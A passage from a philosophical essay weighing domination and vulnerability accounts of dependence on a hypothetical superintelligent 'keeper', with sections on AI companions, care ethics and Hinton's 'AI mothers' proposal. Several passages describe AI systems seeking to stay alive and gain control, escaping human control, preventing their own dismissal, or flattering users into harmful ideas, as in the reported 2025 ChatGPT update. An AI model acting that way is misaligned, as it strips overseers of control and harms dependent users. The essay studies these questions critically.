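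| Fixed keeper | It can overrule people for what it takes to be their good. Against the keeper and its designers. | It may make mistakes or break down and leave people with nothing. Against its designers. | Domination: no, unless people control it. Vulnerability: only if there is a reliable substitute. |
| Indifferent power that knows about people | It can destroy their homes at will. Against the machine, and anyone who could check it. | It fails to protect people whom it can harm. Against the machine, and anyone else who could protect them. | Neither, if it merely happens to spare them. |
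| Indifferent power that does not know about people | None against the machine. Possibly against someone who can direct it. | People are exposed to serious harm. Against anyone who could protect them. | Neither, if it merely happens to spare them. |
| Withdrawing provider | It can stop supplying people at will. Against the provider, until it loses its power over them. | It abandons people who have nowhere else to turn. Against the provider, then anyone else who can help. | Domination: no. Vulnerability: largely, as long as supplies are secure. |

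The entries assume that a machine can be answerable for what it does. If it cannot, the complaints against it would have to be made against people instead.

### Two keepers with different odds

Treating people well answers more of the complaint about vulnerability if vulnerability depends on how likely they are to be harmed. An example with invented numbers shows how much difference this makes.

In a hypothetical case, two keepers, Alder and Birch, are each in charge of a world of 8 billion people. Either could kill everyone in an afternoon, and nobody could resist. The chance per century of turning hostile and killing everyone is 1 in 100 for Alder and 1 in 1,000,000 for Birch. The expected number of deaths in the first century is therefore 80 million under Alder and 8,000 under Birch. If the odds stay the same every century, the chance of having turned hostile reaches 50% after about 6,900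 years for Alder and about 69 million years for Birch.

Alder and Birch dominate people equally, because either could interfere in anything and nobody controls either of them. Pettit can still explain why everyone should prefer Birch, because it is 10,000 times less likely to turn its power on people. But his objection to being under such a power at all applies equally to both, so on his account people would be no freer under Birch than under Alder.

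Some critics of republicanism find such results hard to believe. They imagine a former general who secretly keeps control of a nuclear missile. He makes everyone less secure, but it sounds strange to say that he makes everyone less free. Birch is a better example for republicans, because people would encounter its power in ordinary life, whenever they ate or travelled with its permission.

Vulnerability ethicists would disagree about Birch. Anderson's definition takes into account how probable the bad effects are, so people are far less vulnerable to Birch than to Alder, even though they control neither. Vrousalis requires a substantial risk for absolute vulnerability. A 1 in 100 chance that everyone will die is surely substantial, but a 1 in 1,000,000 chance may not be. He does not require a substantial risk for relational vulnerability. People are relationally vulnerable if they need something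 they can get only from the keeper and the keeper can withhold it, which is equally true of Alder and Birch.

Goodin's own wording is less clear. In another passage that Armstrong quotes, Goodin calls vulnerability "essentially a matter of being under threat of harm", and a one-in-a-million chance of harm hardly sounds like a threat. But he also speaks of an agent capable of causing the harm, and Alder and Birch are equally capable. The reading based on capability seems to fit his principle better, because he makes responsibility depend on how much one party can affect the other's interests. On that reading, people are as vulnerable to Birch as to Alder, and both keepers owe them the same protection.

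The problem with this reading is that it implies engineers who turned Alder into Birch would not make anyone less vulnerable, even though they would prevent 79,992,000 expected deaths in the first century alone. But duties do not seem to weaken as an agent becomes more reliable. A surgeon who has never made a mistake owes her next patient as much care as a clumsy one does. It may be best to use ability to decide who owes protection, and probability to measure how much danger people are in.

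People can also object to a risk because somebody imposed it on them. *Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm 2022) begins with residents of Chandler, Arizona, who attacked the self-driving cars that Google was testing there in 2018. Some slashed tyres, threw rocks or waved guns. They feared the cars were making the streets unsafe, and one car had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy. Anyone who switched Birch on would expose each person to a very small risk, but people could still complain that nobody had asked them. They could make the same complaint about Alder, where much more would be at stake.

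### Whether vulnerability is the other side of power

If people are equally vulnerable to whatever is equally able to harm them, vulnerability may seem to be another name for being in someone's power. Vrousalis argues for a similar view, that vulnerability to another agent always goes together with that agent's power, as defeat goes with victory.

He also explains exploitation, the most familiar abuse of vulnerability, as domination for self-enrichment. A dominator gets people to treat his power as their reason for doing what he wants. In a later version of his pit example, B is lying at the bottom of a pit in the desert. A offers to pull her out if she agrees to work for him for two dollars a day for the rest of her life, and C makes the same offer at one dollar a day. B accepts A's offer and is much better off than she was in the pit, but A still exploits her, since she works for him only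 because of his power over her. Doctors also have power over their patients, but if all goes well, a patient takes the medicine because it will help him, not because of the doctor's power.

Vrousalis uses an example from the philosopher Richard Arneson to argue that vulnerability alone cannot explain exploitation. The only surgeon in a remote region finds that a patient will soon die of cancer unless she operates. He would give her everything he owns, but she charges a modest price that is more than fair to him, and she makes a good living this way. Allen Wood holds that a person exploits others when she treats their vulnerability as an opportunity to advance her own interests, so on his view even this surgeon is an exploiter. Vrousalis replies that she need not dominate her patient, and that whether she does depends on her dispositions and the social arrangements behind the bargain, which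 the example doesn't fully describe.

The best case for reducing vulnerability ethics to a theory of domination is that whenever someone is vulnerable to another agent, that agent has power over her, which is objectionable only if the agent dominates her. Goodin's objection to exploitable dependence would then be an objection to domination, and the concept of vulnerability would add nothing to it.

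The argument does not cover absolute vulnerability, as Vrousalis would accept. Nobody has power over the villagers through the volcano, and the people whom an unknowing machine floods out are in much the same position. He thinks most human misfortunes still involve other people's power. For example, someone who cannot walk is much less handicapped if buildings have ramps and lifts. This is a good reason to ask who could help, but being able to help people does not necessarily make someone their master.

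The equivalence of vulnerability and power also does not show that power matters more. A baby is vulnerable to its parents, and they have a corresponding power over it. That power explains why they can feed the baby, but they have to feed it because it needs food. Vrousalis agrees that power over someone does not amount to domination, and says that any parent or lover knows this. So even if vulnerability to others always coincides with power, it does not always coincide with domination, and a theory of domination would not explain what good parents owe their children.

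Vrousalis's account of domination might also imply that the kind keeper does not dominate people. If the keeper told them to boil their water because it was contaminated, and they boiled it for that reason, its power over them would be no more dominating than a good doctor's. Republicans would object that the keeper could still do as it liked with them. Vrousalis rejects the republican definition of domination, partly because he thinks republicans have not explained well enough what makes power arbitrary. His argument therefore does not show that vulnerability reduces to domination in the republican sense.

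### Whether domination is a kind of vulnerability

The reduction could also go the other way, since domination might just be vulnerability to interference from an agent whom nobody checks. Pettit himself writes that people under a master will complain above all of being "vulnerable to the power of such figures". On this view, a vulnerability ethicist could count having no master, like food and shelter, among the interests that the strong must protect. The kind keeper would then fail in its duty after all, because it could not protect this interest and remain a keeper.

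Vulnerability ethics can reach the republican verdict on the kind keeper by adding the absence of a master to the list of people's interests, but vulnerability does not explain that verdict. People are vulnerable to harms they may suffer, whereas under a keeper they already have a master, however unlikely it is to mistreat them. Birch is therefore no better than Alder in this respect. The addition brings the republican complaint into vulnerability ethics without reducing it to anything else.

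If the vulnerability ethicist leaves the interest in not serving a master off her list of interests to protect, she has trouble with some ordinary abuses of power. Vrousalis objects to Goodin that one can protect someone by exploiting him. In his example, a man's pursuer will kill him unless a factory owner hires him on a sweatshop contract, so the owner protects the man by exploiting him. Some readers may doubt that the owner does anything wrong if there is no other way to save the man. That doubt doesn't apply to a superintelligent keeper that might cure people of a plague only if they promised to serve it forever, when it could have cured them without conditions. Goodin could say that the keeper should have protected their other interests as well as their health. He would then have to include their interest in not serving a master, which republicans said was missing from his account.

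Keeping the complaints apart may also be useful in practice. In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) model mathematically when AI systems really help people. They list domination and exploitation as separate failures, along with unjustified paternalism, coercion and deception. They think researchers make their ethical analysis less precise when they group many such problems together as unfairness or bias. Calling them all forms of vulnerability could have the same effect.

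Agents may also have power over people who do not depend on them. Luck imagines an alien civilisation so advanced that it could interfere with human beings whenever it wanted, and so benevolent that it would do so only when this was right. He finds it suspect to wish that no such civilisation existed. On Pettit's definition, the aliens would dominate human beings if they knew about them and could reach them, even though nobody on Earth would need anything from them. If the aliens lost their power, people would be freer and no worse off in any other way, whereas if a keeper lost its power, people would be freer but would need someone else to feed them.

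## Who owes duties to people who depend on a superintelligence

Under Goodin's principle, the superintelligence itself has the strongest duty to look after the people who depend on it, because nobody else could feed eight billion people. *The Vulnerability Principle* quotes a passage in which Goodin calls "your special ability to help" the crucial factor in deciding who must act.

However, the principle applies only to moral agents, roughly beings that can recognise a reason to act and then act on it. An unaligned superintelligence, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, might understand that people will starve without it and not care. It would still have the duty, just as a father who feels nothing for his children still has to feed them. But if it could not treat anyone's hunger as a reason to act, it would have no duty to people. It might be hard to tell which was the case.

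Either way, hungry people would have to look to someone else for help. When the cardiologist on the plane refuses to get up, the flight attendant has to step in, but under a keeper there might be nobody else who could. *The Vulnerability Principle* also excuses agents who are incapable of helping. If the keeper were incapable of having duties and nobody else could help, everyone might starve without anyone failing in a duty at the time, and any failure would have to have happened earlier.

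### Those who could have acted earlier

Suppose a company starts building a superintelligence with investors' money and switches it on in the fifth year. In the tenth year the government lets it take over the farms, and by the twentieth nobody else can grow food on any significant scale. At the start, the investors can stop the project by withholding their money. Until the fifth year the company can change the machine's design or abandon it, and until the twentieth the government can keep some farms running without it.

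The people who will one day depend on the keeper are vulnerable to the decisions of the investors, the company and the government long before they are vulnerable to the keeper itself. Under Goodin's principle, all three therefore have duties of their own to these people, whether or not the machine can have any.

These duties are harder to measure than the keeper's. If the strength of a duty depends on how much difference its bearer can make, competition between companies seems to weaken it. For example, five companies might be racing to build the same machine, with a 95% chance that one of them succeeds. If one drops out, the other four carry on and the chance falls to 94%, so each company can say that its own decision makes a difference of only one percentage point. The five together, or a government with authority over all of them, could make a difference of 95 points by reducing the chance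 to zero.

That seems right about the government but too lenient toward the company that wins the race. Goodin can hold the five companies responsible as a group, but he sees no important moral difference between acts and omissions. He therefore cannot easily say that the company that built the machine acted worse than a bystander who could have stopped it just as easily.

How the dependence arose may matter. Formosa holds that whether a vulnerability is unjust depends on whether an injustice caused it. It may be unjust that someone is close to starving if others have distributed food unfairly, but not if she foolishly got lost in the desert. People who go hungry because a company made itself the only supplier are like the victim of unfair distribution, while adults who knowingly voted to rely on a keeper are closer to the lost traveller. An unjust history affects whom people can blame, but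 a duty to help doesn't require one, since a passer-by should still give the lost traveller water.

### Protecting dependants and not creating them

If a doctor gets a patient hooked on a drug that only she can make, then supplies it free for forty years, she has protected him, but most people would say that she should never have made him dependent on her. Makers of a superintelligence might likewise have a duty to protect people who already depend on it and a separate duty not to create that dependence.

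The second duty follows fairly directly from Goodin's principle. He describes protecting the vulnerable as mainly preventing threatened harms, and making people dependent exposes them to new ones. *The Vulnerability Principle* therefore takes the principle to require agents to avoid putting vulnerable people at risk, as well as to help those already in danger.

But a duty that rests on preventing harm weakens as the expected harm shrinks. Birch, the more reliable of the two imaginary keepers, had a one-in-a-million chance per century of killing all 8 billion people in its charge, or 8,000 expected deaths. If it also prevented one early death a year for every million people, it would save 8,000 lives a year and 800,000 in a century, a hundred times the expected deaths. If only harm mattered, engineers would have a duty to switch Birch on. Goodin also objects to relying on anyone who has discretion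 over what people need. That objection counts against switching Birch on, but it too seems to weaken as abuse becomes less likely.

His principle therefore supports a duty not to create dangerous dependence. A critic of the kind keeper needs a stronger duty not to create dependence whether or not it is dangerous, and the principle gives that duty much weaker support.

The two duties can also conflict. The duty not to create dependants is a reason to leave the machine off before anybody relies on it, but once everybody does, the duty to protect them is a reason to leave it on, as Minsky's remark about the food supply suggests. A company that had ignored the first duty could then appeal to the second to stay in business, and it might be right that switching the machine off would be worse. So the duty not to create dependence only helps if it takes effect early.

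### AI companions

Companies already encourage people to depend on machines, though on a much smaller scale. Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, examines chatbots that people treat as friends or partners. Lange focuses more on the company that provides the chatbot than on whether the chatbot has the qualities needed to be a friend, which is the question philosophers have mostly asked.

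He describes three occasions when users suddenly noticed that company. In February 2023 the firm Luka removed sexual role-play from its companion app, Replika, and people who had talked to the same companion for months or years found it "cold" and "distant". Over 2023 and 2024 Character.AI tightened its content filters, and familiar characters became evasive or refused to discuss topics they had discussed before. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made ChatGPT so flattering that it endorsed harmful ideas, and the company withdrew the update within days. Users could not prevent or reverse any of these changes from within the conversation.

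Lange sets three conditions that a relationship between two parties must meet if it is to support the commitment, trust and reconciliation that people expect of personal relationships:

- **Independence:** what each party contributes comes from within the relationship and not from an outsider's specifications.
- **Non-control:** no outsider can decide or change at will how either party behaves in it.
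- **Non-substitutability:** no outsider can replace, remake or remove either party while the relationship formally continues.

Friendships normally meet all three conditions, as do many relationships in which a third party has a good deal of authority, but AI companions meet none of them. Parents can ask a nanny to be stricter about bedtime, but they cannot change her temperament, and if they dislike it they have to hire someone else. The company behind an AI companion can change its temperament overnight and leave the record of past conversations intact.

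One result is what Lange calls displaced vulnerability. A woman who tells a friend that she is depressed gives the friend some power over her, but the friend can see her distress, has probably confided in her too, and will have to answer to her for any betrayal. If she confides in an AI companion, the company decides how the companion treats her and what happens to her secrets, but it is outside the interaction and does not answer to her there. If the company changes how the companion treats her, she can reproach the companion, which did not make the change, or write to the company, though only as a customer.

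Lange argues that the company has stronger duties than a doctor or lawyer does, because it creates the vulnerability and profits from the attachment that follows. It gives its product a warm manner and a memory, and makes it gradually more intimate with the user. A doctor, by contrast, usually meets a patient who is already ill.

He also thinks that designing such a product is wrong unless weightier reasons justify it, even if no update ever hurts anyone. To show why, he imagines a financial firm that gives its advisers scripts for winning clients' confidence, and clients who come to confide in their advisers and rely on them. The firm cannot then excuse itself by saying that it made no formal promise or that the contract contained a disclaimer. Even if it treated every client fairly, it could still do wrong by inviting them to expect a lasting personal relationship when it might reassign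 the adviser at any time.

This comes closer to a duty not to create dependants than Goodin's principle does, because it does not vary with the likelihood of harm. One might object that users know they are talking to software. Lange replies that companies design the product so that this knowledge will not determine how people engage with it. His reply is more convincing when the user is a lonely teenager than when the user is an adult who has read about the Replika update and signs up anyway.

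### When no company is in control

Lange limits his argument to systems that cannot resist the companies that run them, and he allows that a sufficiently independent machine could meet his conditions. A superintelligence that had escaped all human control might do better on his test than Replika does, because nobody outside could dictate its behaviour or replace it. Its engineers would have shaped its character, but Lange does not require anyone to be free of past influences, since upbringing shapes people too.

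Vulnerability would then no longer be displaced, because people would be speaking to the party that governed their lives and could complain to it directly. But it might ignore them. The woman with depression had some protection because her friend had also confided in her, whereas a keeper would have nothing to fear from the people who confided in it. Lange presents his conditions as necessary but not sufficient for a good relationship, and the example of the keeper shows why they are not sufficient. A keeper could even change its own personality overnight, leaving people in the same position as Replika's users, because the third condition only rules out changes by an outsider.

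Whoever first encouraged people to rely on the machine would still owe them a duty. A company that had advertised its system as a faithful guardian would remain responsible even if it lost control of it. If anything, losing control would make matters worse, since the company would have invited trust that it could no longer honour. Other duties would lapse because nobody could carry them out, such as the duty to give users notice of a change that nobody can foresee or prevent.

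Lange's argument also doesn't cover every case of dependence on a superintelligence, because the wrong he describes depends on encouraging people to expect a personal relationship. A superintelligence might supply food and medicine as impersonally as a water company, and its makers might never suggest that it cared about anyone. Those makers would not wrong people in Lange's sense, even if people depended on it completely.

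### Duties assigned to the machine

*Situating Vulnerability* argues that an AI system designed to win people's trust and speak like a carer itself owes them duties that follow from their vulnerability. The paper rejects two common ways of protecting users. The first is to restrict sensitive conversations for everyone, which also removes the comfort some isolated people get from them. The second is to apply stricter rules to listed groups, such as minors and the elderly. A 78-year-old widow with heart failure might fall into several groups whose rules conflict, while a man who lost his job last month might fall into none.

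A system should respond to the situation a person is in, which may put their body, emotions, beliefs, decisions or relationships at risk. If someone is in immediate physical danger, the system should interrupt the conversation, say plainly that the situation is urgent and give emergency contacts, because soothing words may delay help. If someone wants it to confirm that people are persecuting them, it should acknowledge their fear without endorsing the belief. It should show people alternatives when they hand over their decisions, and it should never claim to be the only one who understands them.

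The paper adds that, in doing this, the system should infer no more about a person than it needs to, let its assessments expire, change its response when the person disputes them, and prefer mild and reversible measures. Those who govern AI should hold systems accountable for the relationships those systems help create. Evaluators should test for harm over long periods, since each reply may look harmless on its own.

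*Situating Vulnerability* concedes that current systems cannot reliably do all this. Somebody therefore has to decide whether to release a system that will sometimes fail in its duties, and the paper says little about how developers and governments should share that responsibility. A superintelligence, by contrast, could presumably recognise a frightened or lonely person at once, but it might see no reason to respond well, and nobody could hold it accountable if it didn't.

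The paper makes an exception for children and calls for systems to protect them more strongly from the start. A child may learn what to expect of relationships from thousands of ordinary conversations before she is old enough to question it, and no single conversation will show that anything is wrong. The child cannot report the problem, so others must act before there is a complaint. This is even more clearly true of people who have not been born.

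### People not yet born

Goodin thinks the strongest basis for a duty to provide for later generations is their vulnerability to present choices. Later generations cannot bargain or protest, so theories that base duties on agreement have trouble including them. But Janna Thompson points out in *Vulnerability* that Goodin's account has trouble with them too.

The main difficulty with duties to future people is the non-identity problem. A superintelligence that ran the world would change where people lived, whom they met and when they had children. After two hundred years, almost everyone alive would owe their existence to it. A woman born then might find her life worth living and still resent having no say in how the superintelligence ran the world. But she could hardly claim that its makers had left her worse off, because without them she would never have lived. Thompson raises the same problem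 about climate change. One solution is to count the welfare of future populations as a whole, but this might favor a vast population whose lives were barely worth living.

Illiteracy raises another difficulty for Thompson. A person who cannot read is at a disadvantage in a modern society, but she would not be especially vulnerable where hardly anyone could read. Likewise, nobody under a keeper would have less political power than her neighbours. Most people would still think it wrong to deprive future generations of opportunities that people now value, and Thompson thinks an ethics of vulnerability should be able to explain why.

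She answers by treating generations as a series, rather than treating future people as a group whose weakness is that they don't exist yet. Each generation depends on its predecessors for the conditions of a decent life and on its successors to carry out its reasonable wishes. Duties come from this relationship, whoever the successors turn out to be. In one of her examples, a woman is taking a drug that could cause deformities in a foetus, and her doctor advises her to wait before conceiving. The woman ought to wait, even though a child conceived later would be a different child, as in the non-identity problem.

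On Thompson's view, the generation that built a keeper would have an unusually heavy responsibility. Every generation inherits laws and cities it did not choose, but it can later change them. If nobody could ever remove the keeper, the generation that built it might be the last with much say over what its successors inherited. Even a unanimous vote among the living would not fulfill that responsibility, because the power they gave up would also belong to later people.

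### The republican allocation

The woman born under the keeper can complain, on republican grounds, that she has a master. This complaint does not compare her life to any other, so it holds whether or not she would otherwise have existed. Republicans still face the non-identity problem if they also claim that the keeper's makers wronged her in particular.

Republicans address a complaint of domination first to whoever holds the power. If a company still controls the superintelligence, the complaint is against the company. Lange agrees that a provider's control over an AI companion meets Pettit's conditions for arbitrary interference, but his own objection is that providers raise false expectations by encouraging attachment. A provider that never encouraged attachment would not raise those expectations, though with the same control it would still dominate its users. If nobody controls the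 superintelligence, the complaint is against the superintelligence itself, which would have to give up its power or let people control it.

People can also direct the complaint at institutions that could remove or check the power, above all the state, even if those institutions had no part in creating it. Republicans can justify the duty not to build a keeper more directly than Goodin can, because they do not have to show that it would probably harm anyone. But they are no better off than Goodin once no one else can remove or check the keeper's power. Pettit wants complaints to go to someone who could put things right, and by then only the keeper could do so.

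The two accounts might place conflicting demands on a superintelligence. If it gave up its power overnight, it would stop dominating people but might leave billions of them without food. Vulnerability ethicists would insist that it keep feeding them until they could feed themselves. A republican could accept this as long as the people, rather than the superintelligence, decided when they were ready.

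| Bearer | Duty under the vulnerability account | Duty under the domination account |
|---|---|---|
| The superintelligence, if it can have duties | Go on meeting people's needs, and give them time to find a substitute before it stops. | Give up its unchecked power or let people control it. |
| Developers | Do not create dangerous dependence or invite trust that nobody can honour. Help people who already depend on the system. | Do not build a system that would have unchecked power, however kind it would be. |
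| Funders | Withhold money from dangerous projects, so far as this makes a difference. | Withhold money from projects that would give anyone such power. |
| Governments | Restrain companies that cannot restrain one another, keep other supplies available, and help people if the system fails them. | Prevent or check the power while they can, and stay under their citizens' control as they do so. |
| Anyone else able to help | Step in when those with stronger duties fail. | Support efforts to check the power. |
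| The generation that decides whether to build it, toward people not yet born | Leave them the conditions for a decent life, whoever they turn out to be. | Leave them free of a master, or at least able to remove one. |

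## Care by a stronger party as a remedy

Giving a superintelligence something like a parent's love, as Geoffrey Hinton has recommended since 2025, might not be enough to make it safe. Love is only one of the things that make human care safe, and the others might not survive if the carer were stronger than everyone else. The hope is a natural one, though. Almost everyone has spent years in the power of much stronger people, and most came through it well enough because their parents loved them and looked after them.

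### Unequal power and domination

Some people never outgrow their dependence. Kittay (2011), in *The Ethics of Care, Dependence, and Disability*, describes her daughter Sesha, who at forty could not speak, read, or walk without help, and who would probably always depend on others completely. Sesha also loved music, baths, good food and attention. Her carers live alongside her and control the smallest details of her day, whereas city people hardly ever meet the farmers they depend on. Kittay still thinks that Sesha can have a joyful and dignified life with excellent care, and she does not conclude that her daughter lives under a tyranny.

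Because unequal power is unavoidable between a carer and a dependent person, Kittay distinguishes it from domination in *Love's Labor* (1999). In a passage that O'Shea quotes, she defines domination as "the exercise of power over another against her best interests" and for morally illegitimate purposes. A carer who sedates Sesha to get a quiet evening dominates her, while one who gives her the wrong pills by an honest mistake harms her without dominating her. A carer who could get away with sedating her but never does dominates her under Pettit's definition but not under Kittay's.

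O'Shea counts this against Kittay. Someone whose main carer could abuse her with impunity has reason not to annoy him, even if he has never hit her. Kittay's definition would also imply that the kind keeper does not dominate. But a social worker visiting Sesha would need both definitions, Kittay's to know what mistreatment to look for and Pettit's to understand why he should still worry if he finds none.

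Kittay draws on the philosopher Annette Baier's work on trust between unequals. Baier wrote in 1986 that to trust someone is, roughly, to accept being vulnerable to their possible but unexpected ill will. Parents who leave a baby with a neighbour give her an opportunity to harm it, confident that she won't. If they watched her through a camera all evening, they would be relying on the camera rather than trusting her. On this account, trust requires that one person have power over another, so that power is not a flaw in the relationship.

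Some trust is unhealthy, though, and Baier proposed to test trust by asking whether it would survive if each party knew what the other was relying on. Suppose an old man trusts his nurse because he thinks she is fond of him, while she relies on his terror of the nursing home to keep him quiet. His trust would end if he found out. People's trust in a kind keeper might pass this test easily, but they couldn't act on distrust if it arose. Parents who become suspicious of a babysitter can find another, but people who became suspicious of a keeper would have to go on living under it.

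Baier also complained, in a passage that Kittay quotes, that moral philosophers pretend the weak are nearly the equals of the strong. They treat children as future adults, and the dying as continuations of their earlier, more capable selves. This pretence often protects people, but it leaves philosophers with little to say about how the powerful and the powerless should behave toward each other when they really are unequal. Care ethicists have thought about such relationships for decades, which is a good reason to consult them about a superintelligence.

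### What republicans say about care

Jørgensen (2018), in *Care and its constraints*, argues against Pettit using the case of a lonely woman, afraid of dying, who phoned her municipal care office and asked for someone to come and hold her hand. The office refused because hand-holding was not a registered service, and she died that night. Pettit's theory seems to support the office, since nobody dominated the woman by declining to visit. Pettit wants the state to protect people's freedom to associate with willing friends, but he regards a friend's care as partly a gift, which nobody can demand from the public.

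Jørgensen blames Pettit's decision to write his theory of justice for able-minded adults. This choice leaves out childhood and frail old age, when people need the most care, although anyone who lives a full life passes through both. He adds that people probably gain the ability to look others in the eye from the care they receive as children.

This is a strong objection to Pettit's theory of what a state should provide, but a weaker one to his account of domination, because a child or a man with dementia can be in someone's uncontrolled power whether or not he could ever act as a citizen. The story does show, however, that people without a master can still lack something they badly need. A keeper could send someone to hold each dying person's hand. Jørgensen notes that machine animals already do some of this work.

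O'Shea concedes that if justice were only a matter of preventing domination, a government could cut disabled people's services without injustice, provided the cuts left nobody more dependent on arbitrary power. He also doubts that justice requires a new oversight system that would make support workers slightly less domineering but burden them with so many reports that they would help people much less.

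Costa (2013), in *Is Neo‐Republicanism Bad for Women?*, defends Pettit's account of domination between individuals against some feminist objections, but argues that he must amend his account of domination by the state if it is to protect women and other groups fully. A keeper would be at least as much like a state as like a husband or a nurse, since it would govern everybody at once and nobody could leave. Republicans would therefore need Pettit's account of domination by the state, which Costa argues is inadequate as it stands.

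Their practical proposals are more impressive. In *Civic Republican Medical Ethics*, O'Shea (2017) recommends several ways to make doctors' and nurses' power less arbitrary. A hospital can publish its rules on visitors instead of leaving each ward manager to decide. Tribunals can review whether staff should have a power at all, as well as how they have used it. Long-term patients can hold regular meetings at which staff must answer their questions. A patient who has psychotic episodes can agree with her doctors, while she is well, when they may intervene, and carry the agreement on a "crisis card". Her doctors might intervene as often as before, but they will be following her instructions, as Bob followed Andrea's when he kept her key.

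Families are a harder case. O'Shea thinks it is neither feasible nor desirable to make relatives account for how much help they give. He would rather make sure that a sick person could get help elsewhere if the relationship broke down. She would then be less beholden to her family even if she never left.

Feminist critics such as Marilyn Friedman object that the power to care for someone is also the power to harm her. O'Shea replies that republicans need only abolish impunity. A nurse who could infect a wound has much less arbitrary power if the patient dares to complain and somebody will act on the complaint.

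Stephen Latham, who writes about public health, raises a doubt that applies directly to the kind keeper. He asks whether a government might do better to give people the health, security and peace they need, and leave them free for higher things, than to ask them to spend their evenings on committees. O'Shea answers that many republican measures don't take up people's evenings, and that patients know things their doctors do not. He also reports the radical republicans' wager that enabling people to act for themselves is better than acting for them. A superintelligence might already know whatever the patients could tell it, so the argument against a keeper would have to rest mostly on this wager.

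Care ethics and republicanism complement each other fairly well. Care ethicists can describe good care, and republicans can design institutions that protect people when they don't get it. If care ethicists distinguish good carers from bad ones only by their attitudes, they cannot guarantee that a good attitude will last. Republican protection against arbitrary power does not by itself provide food or comfort. In an interview for Careful Thinking's *Disability, dependency, and care*, Kittay describes a tension between insisting on support and preventing those who give it from dominating. She regards it as an unsolved puzzle how "to keep power in the right places and out of the wrong places".

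### What restrains a human carer

If a support worker hits a man with a severe intellectual disability in a group home, the man's sister may notice the bruise when she visits, or the night worker may report it. An inspector may then interview the staff, the home may dismiss the worker, and a court may convict him. These safeguards often fail. *Civic Republican Medical Ethics* quotes a report on services for people with intellectual disabilities which found that support staff controlled every aspect of residents' lives and casually refused their requests. When the safeguards do work, it is because somebody outside the relationship is strong enough to remove the carer from it.

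Children have similar protection. According to Jørgensen, Anca Gheaus defends compulsory, state-regulated childcare partly because it would loosen what she calls the "parental monopoly on care". A child who regularly saw other reliable adults could turn to them if her parents failed her.

Human carers also depend on other people. Kittay stresses this dependence in carers' defence, but it also gives others some power over them. The support worker needs his wages and a good reference, and a harsh father may one day need his children to visit him.

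If the carer were stronger than every outside party, most of these protections would disappear. The man's sister could see the bruise but could not take him home. Every other human would depend on the carer as much as he did, so none could protect him from it. A judge could only ask the carer to obey her, and the carer could ignore a crisis card whenever it chose. Only another carer of about the same power, a second superintelligence, could restrain it. And if the carer needed neither wages nor company, people would have nothing to bargain with.

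Two safeguards might still partly work under a superintelligence. Inspectors help correct honest mistakes as well as catch deliberate abuse, so a well-meaning superintelligence might welcome them. They would be useless if it stopped meaning well, since it could show them whatever it liked. People might also keep their own farms and clinics, much as O'Shea wants sick people to have an alternative to relying on their relatives. These would protect people if the superintelligence lost interest and left, but not if it decided to destroy them.

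For most children, the best safeguard is that they grow up. A girl of three can do little more than cry, but at fifteen she can argue, and at twenty she can leave. Sesha will not outgrow her dependence, so her safety depends heavily on the people around her. Humans would not outgrow their dependence on a superintelligence either. Unless it chose to make them far more capable or to become less powerful itself, they would have to rely on its character.

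### Hinton's AI mothers

Hinton made his proposal at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. According to Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, he expects any smart AI agent to quickly develop two subgoals: to stay alive and to get more control. People who tried to dominate such an agent would lose if it were superintelligent. Boran (2026), in *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, recalls Hinton's suggestion that the agent could manage people as an adult manages a three-year-old, with the digital equivalent of sweets.

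Hinton looked for cases in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, and found only a baby and its mother. The baby can't force its mother to do anything, but it can control her because she cares about it. If developers could give a superintelligence "maternal instincts", it might use its power to protect people instead of replacing them.

He wants AI mothers rather than AI assistants because "an assistant is someone you can fire" and nobody can fire their mother. Presumably he means that a superintelligence could prevent people from firing it, so a plan that depends on firing it would fail just when they need it. A mother looks after her baby without any threat of dismissal. Republicans would accept all this but reply that a carer whom nobody can dismiss fits their definition of a master.

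Many disabled people have campaigned for the opposite of what Hinton proposes. Kittay reports that they often prefer the word "assistance" to "care", because an assistant helps them carry out their own decisions. Judy Heumann, a founder of the Independent Living Movement, said that independence meant making one's own decisions, with or without physical help. Kittay sympathises but worries that this turns the assistant into a mere instrument of someone else's independence. That worry would not apply to a machine with no interests of its own, and such an assistant would seem plainly better than a mother for any adult able to direct it. Hinton can accept this and still argue that people will not be able to keep a superintelligence as their assistant, and that a mother is the best they can hope for.

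He also argues that the care would last, because most superintelligent mothers would not want people to die and so would not want to get rid of their maternal instinct. A human mother would refuse a pill that made her indifferent to her son and left her free to enjoy herself, because she would judge the offer by what she cares about now and see that her son would suffer. A machine that cared about people and could rewrite itself would have the same reason to preserve that care.

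This shows only that the machine would not give up its care on purpose. It could still lose the instinct by accident while rewriting something else, or come to interpret it differently. Hinton's claim also covers only "most" such machines. If there were a hundred, each with an independent 99% chance of keeping its care, the chance that all of them kept it would be about 37%. The others might be able to restrain one that lost it, but people would then depend on the outcome of a fight they could not join.

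Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame*, reissued an interview from August 2025 in which Hinton said of superintelligent systems: "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies." Boran notes that he has repeated the proposal since, for example on Canadian radio in February 2026. Hinton does not think that anyone has built such a system. In September, according to Ma's *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (2026), he said that the main concern of present systems was to achieve whatever goal people gave them, not people's well-being. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) reports that he again contrasted the mother with an obedient assistant when he spoke in Tenerife in October. By then, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026),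 he questioned whether the protective drive could endure in systems able to change their own code.

### Does a baby control its mother?

A crying baby can get its mother out of bed at three in the morning, so Hinton is right that it has some power over her. In *Love's Labor*, Kittay describes how a dependant can tyrannise a carer who is too committed to leave. But this power extends only as far as the carer's attachment. The baby can get itself fed, but it has no say in whether the family moves to another city, and its mother will not give it a bread knife however much it cries. The baby influences its mother but does not control her in the way that Andrea controls what Bob does with her key. People under a maternal superintelligence would have the same sort of influence as the baby.

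The mother is also not the only example of a more capable person under a less capable one's control. Clients direct lawyers who know far more law than they do, and patients refuse operations that their surgeons recommend. Hinton could reply that clients and patients depend on courts and regulators for this control, and that no court could overpower a superintelligence. That is a fair reply, but mothers also look after their babies among relatives, neighbours, teachers and police officers, who step in when a mother fails. These people are partly responsible for mothers' good record, and nobody knows how good it would be if no one could intervene.

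### Biology and gender

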